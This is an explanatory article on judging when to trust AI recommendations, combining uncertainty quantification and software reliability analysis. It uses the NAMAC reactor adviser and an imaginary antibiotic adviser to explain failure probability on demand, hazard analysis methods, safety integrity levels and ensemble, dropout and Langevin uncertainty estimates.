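# Uncertainty quantification and software reliability analysis for deciding when to trust an AI system's recommendations

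## Two kinds of evidence about an AI recommendation

Uncertainty quantification and software reliability analysis are two ways of judging how far to rely on a computer system. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a single output may be from the truth, while software reliability analysis estimates how often a whole program fails in its expected use. Both matter for recommendation systems, which are AI systems that produce advice a person or another system may act on. For example, a reactor operator might use one to decide which pump to speed up, or a doctor might use one to help judge whether a scan looks normal.

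Whoever receives an AI recommendation must act on it, check it or ignore it. Checking takes time, and in the reactor accident described below, the fuel passes its temperature limit in less than a minute. How doubtful the recommendation is and how often the system fails both matter to this choice. The doubt changes with every input, so it has to be estimated when the recommendation is made. The failure rate describes the system and its use as a whole, and someone has to estimate it before the system goes into the control room, because it affects whether the system should be there.

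Rueß and Burton (2022) make much the same distinction in *Safe AI*. They separate the safety of a system working in an open setting that nobody can specify completely from the narrower question of whether a trained model stays within certain bounds of uncertainty for a given set of inputs. Their running example is a car's automatic emergency brake. The brake's software can attach a confidence level to every object it detects, but engineers still have to decide how much uncertainty the rest of the car can tolerate.

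### NAMAC, an adviser for reactor operators

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) is a research prototype that recommends actions to the operators of advanced nuclear reactors. North Carolina State University built it with Idaho National Laboratory and the company Zachry Nuclear Engineering. *Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors* (Lin, 2022) describes the control room that NAMAC is meant to improve, where operators work from thousands of pages of paper procedures and must follow them one at a time and in order, even though several signals may arrive at once. NAMAC is not meant to replace the operators. Its goal, according to *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021), is to use as much knowledge as possible, especially in emergencies.

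NAMAC's main parts are digital twins, which are models of the plant that take in live data from it. An early demonstration shows how they fit together. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, connected NAMAC to a simulator of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled American test reactor that closed in 1994. One of the two main pumps slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. Ten seconds into the accident the researchers paused the simulator and passed its sensor data to NAMAC, which worked through these steps:

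1. A diagnosis model, here a small neural network, inferred the temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel. The study assumed that no sensor can measure it, so the network worked from sodium temperatures at three places in the reactor.
2. A strategy inventory listed the available actions. Each combined a new speed for the healthy pump with a fuel temperature at which to start speeding it up.
3. A prognosis model, also a neural network, forecast the highest fuel temperature that would follow from each action.
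4. A ranking step subtracted each forecast from the safety limit of 685°C and recommended the action with the largest margin.
5. After the action, NAMAC compared the fuel temperature that it inferred from new measurements with the forecast. If the gap is too wide, this step (the discrepancy checker) calls for a scram, the rapid shutdown of the reactor.

The recommendation was to run the healthy pump at 150% of its normal speed immediately. NAMAC forecast a peak of 664.1°C, which left a margin of 20.9°C. The peak in the simulator was 655.5°C. Without any action, it would have reached 698.8°C about 53 seconds after the fault began.

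This result is good, but the test conditions were favorable. The researchers used the same simulation program to generate the training data and to simulate the reactor in the test, so that any error would come from the neural networks. The run therefore provides little evidence about errors caused by differences between the simulator and a real plant. The researchers also assumed negligible sensor error and paused the simulation while NAMAC computed. They then slowed the pump at other rates. At the training rate, NAMAC correctly forecast in every case whether the temperature would exceed the limit. In accidents more severe than any in the training data, it forecast safe temperatures in a significant share of the cases that turned out unsafe. The discrepancy checker was off for that test; when it is on, such a mistake should lead to a scram.

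### Why the separate models and the whole system both need checking

Lin, Bao and Dinh (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and software risk analysis for digital twins*, reviewed methods that might give NAMAC's users grounds for trust and arranged them in two tiers. Uncertainty quantification supports a "bottom-up" assessment of each digital twin. Software risk analysis supports a "top-down" assessment of the control system that contains the twins. It includes hazard analysis, which looks for ways the system can go wrong, and estimates of how often it will. The review is meant as a starting point for further work.

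The same three researchers had explained the reasoning a year earlier in *On the Formalization of Development and Assessment Process for Digital Twins* (Lin, Dinh and Bao, 2020). The paper reports that a major concern for regulators and the nuclear industry is whether developers build and assess digital twins to the standard that the decision at hand requires. Testing a single model cannot show this. The bottom-up part of the assessment covers each twin's accuracy and how well it handles new data. The top-down part covers how the twins affect one another and how the assembled system performs. The researchers look to software reliability methods for the system's failure rates and its probabilities of failing when needed.

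NAMAC's 2020 demonstration shows why the first part is not enough. Lin and colleagues accepted a model if its typical error stayed within 5% of the quantity it predicted, which they put at ±30°C. The recommended action had a margin of 20.9°C, so a prognosis model could pass the acceptance test and still be wrong about whether the fuel would stay below the limit. (The actual models had typical errors of only 1.42°C and 0.54°C in training, although the diagnosis was off by as much as 13°C during the run.) The researchers also found that a diagnosis error strongly affects which control actions the inventory offers, and that errors in the inventory and the forecast lead to errors in the recommended action.

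According to *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022), a digital system can fail through unforeseen interactions even if none of its software modules fails. Suppose the code between two models passes on a temperature reading that is thirty seconds old. The reading looks ordinary, so the prognosis model's uncertainty estimate stays low even though the advice is wrong. An analyst who studied only the models' uncertainty would miss this error, but a test of the assembled system might catch it.

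The top-down part is also insufficient on its own, because an operator can't use a failure rate for the assembled system to tell a sound recommendation from a poor one. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML Uncertainty Quantification*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires uncertainty estimates in its licensing framework for advanced reactors. But the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) notes a lack of standards for reporting uncertainty where engineers use AI and machine learning.

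### Why software that never wears out has a failure probability

A pump can fail because a bearing wears, so the same pump doing the same job may run today and seize tomorrow. Software does not wear out, and a program that has failed will fail again under exactly the same conditions. Engineers call such failures systematic. NAMAC's first neural networks are similar because their weights stay fixed after training, so the same input always gives the same output. It can therefore seem odd to assign probabilities to such failures. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) notes that in 1997 the US National Research Council reported concern among software specialists about whether failure probabilities suit software at all.

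The usual reply is that the randomness comes from the inputs. A fault in a program does nothing until an input triggers it, and nobody knows when that will happen. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes from this that the same probabilistic measures suit both systematic and random faults. Bev Littlewood, who first published on the subject in 1973, was still defending the point in 2015 in a mailing-list debate, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. When a critic objected that the environment is random but the software is not, Littlewood agreed, but replied that a program that encounters its faults at random must also fail at random.

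The argument has a simple mathematical form. Call each occasion on which someone asks the system for a recommendation a demand. Let q(x) be the probability that a demand is of type x in actual use; these probabilities together make up the operational profile. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on demands of type x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then

pfd = Σ q(x) · f(x),

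with the sum taken over all types of demand. Nothing about f is random. Suppose that an adviser like NAMAC goes wrong whenever a pump stops within ten seconds, and at no other time. At a plant where one pump accident in 1,000 is that abrupt, its pfd is 0.001. At a plant with older pumps, where one accident in 50 is that abrupt, the same code has a pfd of 0.02.

A second reason for using probability is that the assessor does not know f either. If engineers knew which inputs trigger a fault, they would repair it or keep those inputs away from the system. Nobody has located most of the remaining faults, so an assessor can only estimate their combined weight from how the system behaves.

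Statisticians usually treat the demands as Bernoulli trials, each with two possible results and the same chance of failure. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* traces more than forty years of this approach and credits it with success in assessing the protection systems of British nuclear power plants. In work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2013) explored how to include software failures in models of plant risk. As *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains, the pfd in this model stays constant over the product's life, and earlier results don't affect later ones. A thousand successes in a row don't change the chance of failure on the next demand, though they should change the assessor's belief about that chance.

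The coin model does not always fit an AI adviser. Retraining a neural network changes f, so the old pfd no longer applies. Demands may also come in clusters. If NAMAC misreads a pump accident after ten seconds, it may well misread the same accident after fifty, so it would be safer to count the whole accident as one demand than to count each request for advice. These limits on how an assessor may use the pfd seem a better reason for caution than the objection that software is deterministic.

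### The basic terms

The examples below assume one requirement, that the recommended action keeps the fuel under 685°C.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect in the system that can cause a failure | The training data include no accident in which the pump stops within ten seconds |
| Failure | An output that does not meet the stated requirement | NAMAC recommends an action that lets the fuel reach 690°C |
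| Demand | One occasion on which someone or something asks the system for a recommendation | A pump slows down and the operator needs a strategy |
| Probability of failure on demand (pfd) | The chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the operational profile | An average of two failures in every 1,000 pump accidents is a pfd of 0.002 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Uncertainty from noise in the data, which more data of the same kind does not remove | A sensor's readings scatter by 2°C, however many of them the training set holds |
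| Epistemic uncertainty | Uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which suitable further data can reduce | The model is unsure about sudden pump stops, and simulating some would help |

A fault can sit in a system for years without causing a failure because no demand triggers it. In a neural network, the fault may be a gap in the training data, as in the table, rather than a wrong line of code. An engineer can address epistemic uncertainty by gathering data where they are missing, while aleatoric uncertainty calls for a better sensor or a wider safety margin.

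### When the two answers differ

A hypothetical system gave 10,000 recommendations in a test drawn from its operational profile, and ten were wrong, so 0.001 is a fair estimate of its probability of failure on demand (pfd). Of the 10,000 demands, 9,990 resembled the training data, and the system failed on four of them. The other ten were unlike anything in the training data, and it failed on six. The failure rate was therefore 0.04% on the familiar demands and 60% on the unfamiliar ones, about 1,500 times as high.

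An operator who relies on the 99.9% figure when facing an unfamiliar input is making a mistake. The figure is correct, but it is an average over all demands and doesn't account for what the operator knows about this one, which is that the input is unfamiliar. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would signal this by rising sharply. In later work on NAMAC, *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024) describes thresholds on epistemic uncertainty that mark an input as outside the training data, and feeds the result into an overall trustworthiness score.

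The average failure rate matters too, and it depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. If they made up one in 100 demands at another plant instead of one in 1,000, the same system would fail on about 0.64% of demands there, more than six times as often. The plant's managers could not judge from warnings on individual unfamiliar inputs whether that rate was acceptable.

The 60% figure is imprecise. With six failures in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 26% to 88%, and cases are scarce because inputs of this kind are rare by definition. The operator can tell from the uncertainty estimate that the input is unusual, but needs a record of failures on similar inputs to judge how dangerous that is. Even if the true failure rate were 26%, the operator would do better to check the advice or shut the reactor down.

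## Defining failure, expected use and the tolerable failure rate

A system that makes ten wrong recommendations in 10,000 has a failure rate of 0.1%, but that figure depends on what counts as wrong, what counts as one recommendation and which requests are included. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists ten matters that an assessor has to settle before claiming that a system is reliable. Six of them come before any testing. The table fills them in for an adviser like NAMAC and for an imaginary hospital system that recommends antibiotics.

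| What to fix | Reactor adviser | Antibiotic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Required service | Recommend a pump action that keeps the fuel under 685°C | Recommend a drug and dose that suit the infection and the patient |
| Unit of exposure | One pump accident | One prescription |
| Failure and severity | Severe: the action lets the fuel pass 685°C. Minor: the advice is to shut down when a faster pump would have been enough | Severe: the dose could injure the patient. Minor: a cheaper drug would have worked as well |
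| Oracle (the procedure that decides whether an output was a failure) | A simulator run of the recommended action | Two pharmacists who review each case separately |
| Operational profile | How often pumps slow down at this plant, how fast and how far | The mix of patients and infections at this hospital |
| System version | Network weights, list of actions, sensor settings | Model, prompt, drug database, link to patient records |

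The choice of unit can change the failure rate. Suppose the reactor adviser gives five recommendations in each of 1,000 simulated accidents, and ten of the 5,000 are wrong. That is 0.2% per recommendation. If the ten errors fall in ten different accidents, 1% of accidents include bad advice, but if they all fall in two accidents, only 0.2% do. The plant's managers care about accidents, so the accident is the better unit. For a language model that settles billing disputes, Zhao suggests using the whole conversation as the unit. The assessor then has to define when a conversation ends and how to count one that the customer abandons.

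A failure rate cannot be calculated without a record of exposure, such as miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California between late 2017 and late 2019. The companies rank in a different order by number of events than by events per mile.

Changes other than retraining can also make an old failure rate estimate out of date. A hospital that updates its drug database has a new version of the system, even if the model is the same. Zhao adds that a change of oracle needs the same care, since stricter reviewers can raise the measured failure rate of a system that has not changed.

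### Which outputs count as failures

Failures differ in severity, and a single failure rate can hide this. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that reads traffic lights. Mistaking a red light for green is dangerous, while mistaking green for red only slows the car. If the software misreads 1% of lights and nine in ten of those errors are harmless, the failure rate that matters for safety is 0.1%.

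It is less obvious how to count cases where the system declines to answer. Many recommendation systems have a gate, which is a rule or component that can withhold a doubtful recommendation and pass the case to a fallback, such as a human or a simpler program. Pan and colleagues argue that the assessor should count a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or asks for human review. This seems right, because developers would have a reason to make their systems guess if every abstention counted as a failure.

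But the abstention has to be justified, or a system that never answered would have a perfect record. Suppose the antibiotic adviser handles 1,000 cases, answering 900, nine of them wrongly, and abstaining on 100. Reviewers find that the patient's record had too little information to support a choice in 80 of those 100 cases, and enough in the other 20. The severe failure rate is then 0.9% of all cases, or 1% of the cases answered, and the rate of needless abstention is 2% of all cases. A reliability claim has to specify which rate it uses. It should also set a minimum share of cases that the system must answer. The reactor adviser also needs a time limit for abstaining, because an abstention 50 seconds into a pump accident leaves the operator no time to do anything else.

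Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning. For example, the antibiotic adviser might choose the right drug because it assumed a penicillin allergy that appears nowhere in the record, and the same kind of error could harm the next patient. These failures are difficult to count because someone must judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and Pan and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation may be invented after the fact. An assessor would do better to count these cases separately, because otherwise doctors can't tell from the failure rate how often the advice is wrong.

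### Errors in the oracle

The oracle also makes mistakes. Suppose that pharmacists review 10,000 prescriptions, ten of which are wrong. They catch nine of the ten, but they also reject 1% of the 9,990 good ones, which is about 100. The measured failure rate is then 1.09%, when the true rate is 0.1%. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real failures, so somebody should recheck every case that the first reviewers marked as a failure.

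Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody goes back to them. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues of three families of language models. Versions trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People checking the answers overlooked some errors, particularly on difficult questions. The measured failure rate may therefore be most misleading on the hardest cases.

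A reactor adviser is hard to test because nobody can run the same accident twice to see what another action would have done. The practical oracle is therefore a simulator. If the same simulator also supplied the training data, as in NAMAC's 2020 demonstration, the test will not reveal mistakes in the simulator's physics.

### Finding failures one component at a time

The first table lists the obvious failures. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for the rest. One of the oldest methods is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes back to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems. As Thomas (2012) describes it in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, the analyst lists the components, then the ways each could fail to do its job (the failure modes), then the causes and effects of each failure mode. A variant called FMECA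 adds the severity and probability of each effect and ranks the failure modes by the two together.

Take one wrong recommendation. During a pump accident, an adviser like NAMAC recommends running the healthy pump at 110% of normal speed when only 150% would be enough, and the fuel reaches 690°C. An FMEA might include these rows:

| Component | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
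| Sodium temperature sensor | Reads too low | Drift since the last calibration | The fuel seems cooler than it is, so the list of actions includes only mild ones |
| Diagnosis network | Infers too low a fuel temperature | The pump slowed faster than any in the training data | The same |
| Strategy inventory | Strongest actions missing | Out-of-date limit on pump speed | The system picks the best of a poor list |
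| Prognosis network | Forecasts too low a peak | The accident is more severe than any in the training data | A mild action seems to leave the largest margin |
| Discrepancy checker | Gives no alarm | Threshold set too wide | The reactor keeps running although the fuel is hotter than forecast |

The worksheet is useful because each row identifies something an engineer can fix or test. For example, the sensor needs more frequent calibration, and the two networks need training data that includes faster and more severe accidents.

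Thomas mainly criticizes the method for leaving out accidents in which no component fails. At Three Mile Island in 1979, an indicator lamp suggested that a relief valve was closed when it was stuck open, and a gauge suggested that there was enough water. Both instruments worked as designed. The fault was in their requirements, which a list of broken components would not have included. FMECA also starts each scenario from a single failure, so it omits accidents that require two failures at once. In the worksheet above, a low forecast might do no harm unless the discrepancy checker also failed to flag it.

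### Finding failures in the control of the whole system

Thomas's preferred alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and then draws who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The third step is to list unsafe control actions, and the fourth is to work out how each one could come about. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four ways for this to happen:

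1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
3. The command is safe in itself but comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

A full entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. In the reactor example, the operator (controller) gives the order to speed up the healthy pump (command) too late (type) while the other pump is slowing down (context), and the fuel passes 685°C (hazard). The entry must include the context because the same order would be a mistake on a normal day.

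An adviser does not fit neatly into this scheme because it has no authority over the pumps. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*, met the same difficulty with the display and alarm systems in control rooms. Their answer is the "unsafe information flow", a failure in a digital component that processes information for a controller but cannot act on the plant itself. It too has four types:

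| Type | Example from the adviser | What the operator might then do |
|---|---|---|
| No information when the controller needs it | No recommendation while a pump is slowing down | Leave the healthy pump at normal speed |
| Information when there is no need for it | A recommendation to speed up a pump in normal running | Disturb a healthy reactor |
| Information early, late or out of order | The right recommendation, 45 seconds late | Speed up the pump after the fuel has overheated |
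| A wrong value | 110% when the reactor needs 150% | Speed up the pump too little |

The last row is the wrong recommendation from the worksheet, so both methods find it. STPA adds most in the third row. Suppose that the adviser receives its data ten seconds into the accident and takes 15 seconds to compute, the display takes five seconds to refresh, and the operator takes 25 seconds to read and check the advice. The operator then acts at 55 seconds, two seconds after the fuel would have peaked in NAMAC's demonstration. An analyst using FMEA could list "too slow" as a failure mode, but nothing here is slower than its specification. The demonstration could not have revealed the problem either, because the researchers paused the simulator while NAMAC computed.

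STPA also has gaps. It deliberately assumes the worst case, and analysts following the handbook keep an unsafe action on the list even where a safeguard exists. This guards against complacency, but the list does not separate likely failures from remote ones, whereas analysts doing an FMECA at least try to rank them. Bao and colleagues add that analysts using STPA often leave out details such as backup components until the last step. The drifting sensor is the first row of the FMEA, but an analyst using STPA would find it only by tracing the causes of a wrong value back to the sensor. It therefore makes sense to use STPA and FMEA together. Bao and colleagues combine STPA with fault trees, which map how component failures add up to a system failure.

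### A version of FMEA for AI systems

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by sorting failures into four levels:

1. Technical components, such as a wrong prediction or a delayed answer.
2. The operating loop, such as a skipped check or a late call for human help.
3. The system's conduct, such as an action that nobody authorized.
4. The network of several AI systems and the people who govern it, such as one agent's error spreading to others.

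For each failure mode, the table lists typical causes, signals for detecting it, and controls. Two rows apply directly to the wrong pump recommendation. The first is drift away from the training data, which might follow a change of sensors. Its signals include a rising error on a fixed set of test cases, and its controls include monitoring and handling affected inputs more cautiously. The second is overconfidence. Its signal is errors made with high confidence, and its controls include abstaining and referring the case to a person.

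The second level narrows the gap with STPA. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed on its own. A component-by-component FMEA might well miss this, while the AI version has rows for stale memory and lost information. These rows are general, though, so an analyst still has to study the particular plant to learn that 55 seconds is too late.

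Neither method gives a failure rate. Pan and colleagues use reports of AI incidents only to classify causes, because the reports rarely include how many times the system ran without trouble.

### Why the same model fails at different rates for different users

Once the list of failures is fixed, how often they occur depends on how people use the system. Suppose a language model does two types of task for a hospital. It fails on 0.1% of routine dose checks and on 5% of questions about patients with several interacting drugs. A general ward sends it the two types in the ratio 95:5, and an intensive care unit in the ratio 60:40. The pfds are:

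General ward: 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345, or about 0.35%

Intensive care: 0.60 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.0206, or about 2.1%

The same model produces six times as many failures in the intensive care unit as on the general ward. Even on the general ward, difficult questions make up only 5% of the work but cause 72% of the failures.

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model and its users together. Zhao illustrates this with an earlier assessment of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Averaging these scores in proportion to use, a user with 90% of their questions from the first set would get about 87% right answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

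Users may also have different requirements, so an answer that one ward accepts can be a failure on another. They also phrase the same request differently. Zhao cites tests by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, changed by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning. For a language model, the assessor therefore has to replace the 0 or 1 in the pfd formula with the share of failures across the ways these users actually phrase the request. The tests show how large the effect can be, but not how often it matters, since most users may never type the worst format.

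### Why hard tests do not measure the failure rate in use

Zhao separates two purposes of testing. Debug testing is meant to find faults so that developers can remove them, and it favours difficult and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing checks whether the system is reliable enough by treating it as if it were already in use. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

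Many public benchmarks, like the driving lesson, contain a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary use does. If nine-tenths of a benchmark consisted of the difficult drug questions, the hospital's model would fail on 4.5% of it, which doesn't match its failure rate on either ward. A rival model that fails on 0.5% of routine checks and 3% of difficult questions would do better on this benchmark, failing on 2.8% of it. The rival would also be the better choice for intensive care, where it would fail on 1.5% of requests. But on the general ward it would fail on 0.63% of requests, nearly twice as often as the first model.

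Hard cases can still contribute to an estimate if the assessor records the two types of task separately. Each ward can then weight the results by its own mix of tasks to estimate its own failure rate. Weighting can't make up for types of request that the benchmark left out.

Counting faults is no substitute for measuring failures. Zhao cites Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the recorded faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. (With 5,000 installations, such a fault would turn up somewhere about once a year.) Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year on one installation. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. A developer who repairs 100 faults may therefore have made almost no difference to the user. Software with many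 known faults can also be reliable if its users hardly ever trigger them.

### Setting a target for the failure rate

Whether 0.35% is good enough depends on what a failure leads to. For a protection system that acts only occasionally, an explanation by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), reproduced in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, gives the rate of hazardous events as the rate of demands multiplied by the average probability of failure on demand. A recommendation system usually has someone or something behind it that may catch the error. If m is the chance that this fallback misses a wrong recommendation, then

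accidents per year = demands per year × pfd × m,

and so the highest acceptable pfd is the tolerable number of accidents per year divided by (demands per year × m).

Suppose that a plant has one pump accident every two years, that overheated fuel is tolerable once in 10,000 years, and that the operator is expected to miss one wrong recommendation in ten. The target failure rate is 0.0001 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.002, or one failure in 500 pump accidents. If the operator missed half of the wrong recommendations, the target would fall to 0.0004. If there were no fallback, it would fall to 0.0002.

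The value of m therefore needs as much scrutiny as the pfd. The British safety regulator HSE uses 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care might achieve. Those figures are for operators responding to the plant, and Zhou's study suggests that operators who have received confident and plausible advice from a computer may do worse. The formula also assumes that the fallback's errors are independent of the system's. NAMAC's discrepancy checker relies on the same inferred fuel temperature as the recommendation, so one bad diagnosis could make both wrong.

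Society has to decide what accident rate is tolerable. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators apply. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, French railways require a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and a new medical device in the United States must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Dong and colleagues found no commonly accepted practice for systems that learn, though many proposals use average human performance as the standard.

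If operators without an adviser let the fuel overheat in one pump accident in 50, matching them would allow pfd × m to be as high as 0.02. With m at 0.1, the adviser could be wrong in one accident in five, which is 100 times the target of 0.002.

### The IEC 61508 bands, and when to use a rate per hour

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, groups targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A summary by the manufacturer PR electronics gives these limits:

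| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

The reactor target of 0.002 falls in the SIL 2 band, and the two stricter targets fall in SIL 3, so the plant's assumption about its operator changes the required SIL by one level. To claim a level, engineers must meet the numerical target and also satisfy the standard's requirements for how they design, build and maintain the system.

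Low demand means no more than one demand a year, according to HSE. Above that, or where the system works continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour. The measures differ because a system that acts once in several years can fail without consequence until somebody needs it, so the number of demands matters. Software that steers a car is in constant use, so a failure endangers the car almost at once, and the software's failure rate is also the rate of hazardous events.

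Failure rates per hour can look reassuringly small. If a million cars each drove 300 hours a year, and their steering software failed dangerously 0.0000001 times an hour, the fleet would have 30 dangerous failures a year.

An antibiotic adviser falls between the two cases. It receives thousands of requests a year, but each is separate and has its own answer. A probability of failure per prescription is more useful to the doctor, and the hospital can convert it to a rate over time. At 10,000 prescriptions a year, a pfd of 0.0001 means an average of one wrong prescription a year, or about 0.0001 per hour.

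The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next one. A draft published by the British standards body BSI extends the standard to some classes of AI software, with extra requirements for one of them.

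## Estimating the uncertainty of a single recommendation

Neither a target such as one failure in 500 pump accidents nor the output of an ordinary neural network shows an operator how far a particular forecast might be wrong. The network might output a fuel temperature of 642°C whether the true value is likely to be within 3°C of that or within 50°C. *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2023) tested several ways to estimate the likely error of the NAMAC network that infers the temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel.

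### A network that predicts its own variance

The simplest change is to give the network a second output. Next to its best estimate μ, it outputs a variance σ², which describes how widely the true value is likely to scatter around μ. Engineers train such a network to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the training examples, where y is the true temperature:

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

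The fraction penalizes errors much larger than the predicted uncertainty, and the logarithm penalizes predicting a large uncertainty everywhere. If the error is 3°C, the penalty is 4.5 for a predicted σ of 1°C, 1.6 for 3°C and 2.3 for 10°C. Training therefore pushes the predicted σ towards the typical size of the error.

This adds almost no computation, since only the output layer grows. The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that the training examples are independent, but readings taken seconds apart in the same accident aren't. According to a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the formula also gives less weight to examples with a large predicted variance, so during training the network may neglect the regions it fits badly.

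The larger limitation is that the second output captures only aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data. In an accident unlike any in the training set, the network extrapolates the variance as well as the temperature, so it could output an uncertainty of 3°C when its temperature prediction is wrong by 50°C.

### Ensembles, dropout and Langevin sampling

Engineers estimate epistemic uncertainty by finding many different networks that all fit the training data and measuring how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to spread out where data are missing, because training makes them similar only where data are plentiful. There are three common ways to obtain these networks.

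A **deep ensemble** is a group of networks trained separately, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. Gillis and Trappenberg report that five networks is the usual number and that adding more helps little. Separate training runs tend to produce quite different solutions, which is probably why ensembles usually do better than the alternatives in comparisons. Correcting each network's confidence estimates removes part of that advantage.

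Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. In Monte Carlo dropout, the engineer leaves dropout on during use, runs the same input many times and takes the variance of the answers as the estimate of uncertainty. A team that already trains with dropout can do this with almost no extra work. But every run uses a variant of the same trained network, so the answers tend to be too similar, especially for inputs far from the training data. The size of the estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers usually choose for other reasons.

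**Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).** This method adds random noise to training. Each step changes the weights by

(ε/2) × (slope of the log posterior) + noise with variance ε,

where the posterior is the probability distribution of the weights given the data, and ε is the step size. The slope pulls the weights towards values that fit the data, and the noise stops them from settling. After a long "burn-in" period the engineer saves the weights at intervals, and the saved networks serve as a sample of all the plausible ones. In theory the step size should shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. Wang and colleagues held it constant after burn-in, a common simplification that makes the sample approximate.

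These are the settings that Wang and colleagues used:

| Method | Networks or runs behind each estimate | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10 networks | Ten times the training and storage | Separately trained networks differ where data are missing |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10,000 runs of one network | Computing time in use | Random thinning imitates the spread of plausible networks |
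| SGLD | 400 or 1,000 saved networks | 800,000 to 1.74 million training steps before saving any | The noisy path visits plausible weights in the right proportions |

The NAMAC networks are small, so 10,000 runs may be feasible even during an accident. They would take too long for a large model, so engineers have looked for methods that need less computation. Some of these lose the variation between members that makes an ensemble useful. In BatchEnsemble, for example, members share most of their weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that the members then behave almost identically. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process may be a better option. It is a single network built so that inputs unlike the training data stay far from that data in its internal calculations, and it performs nearly as well as a deep ensemble with about as much computation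 as one run.

### How the methods did on the reactor network

Wang and colleagues first trained a simple network on 42 simulated pump accidents and tested dropout and SGLD on 13 others. In four accidents similar to the training set, both methods gave low uncertainty and the predicted temperatures were accurate. In six accidents that were more severe, both the uncertainty and the errors rose once the failing pump had stopped slowing down. In the last three, the healthy pump never sped up, and the SGLD estimates of fuel temperature became physically impossible. Their uncertainty was also very large, so an operator would have had reason to distrust them.

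The uncertainty in degrees was less useful than the ranking. In the similar accidents, the estimated standard deviation was about 13.5°C for dropout and 10°C for SGLD, while most errors were under 5°C. Dropout overstated the uncertainty here, although it has a reputation for understating it. An operator can't assume such figures are accurate until someone has compared them with actual errors, which is the subject of calibration.

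In a second test, Wang and colleagues compared deep ensembles with SGLD on a network that takes the sequence of readings into account. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best ensemble, whose members also predicted their own variance, scored about 1, and SGLD scored over 0.96.

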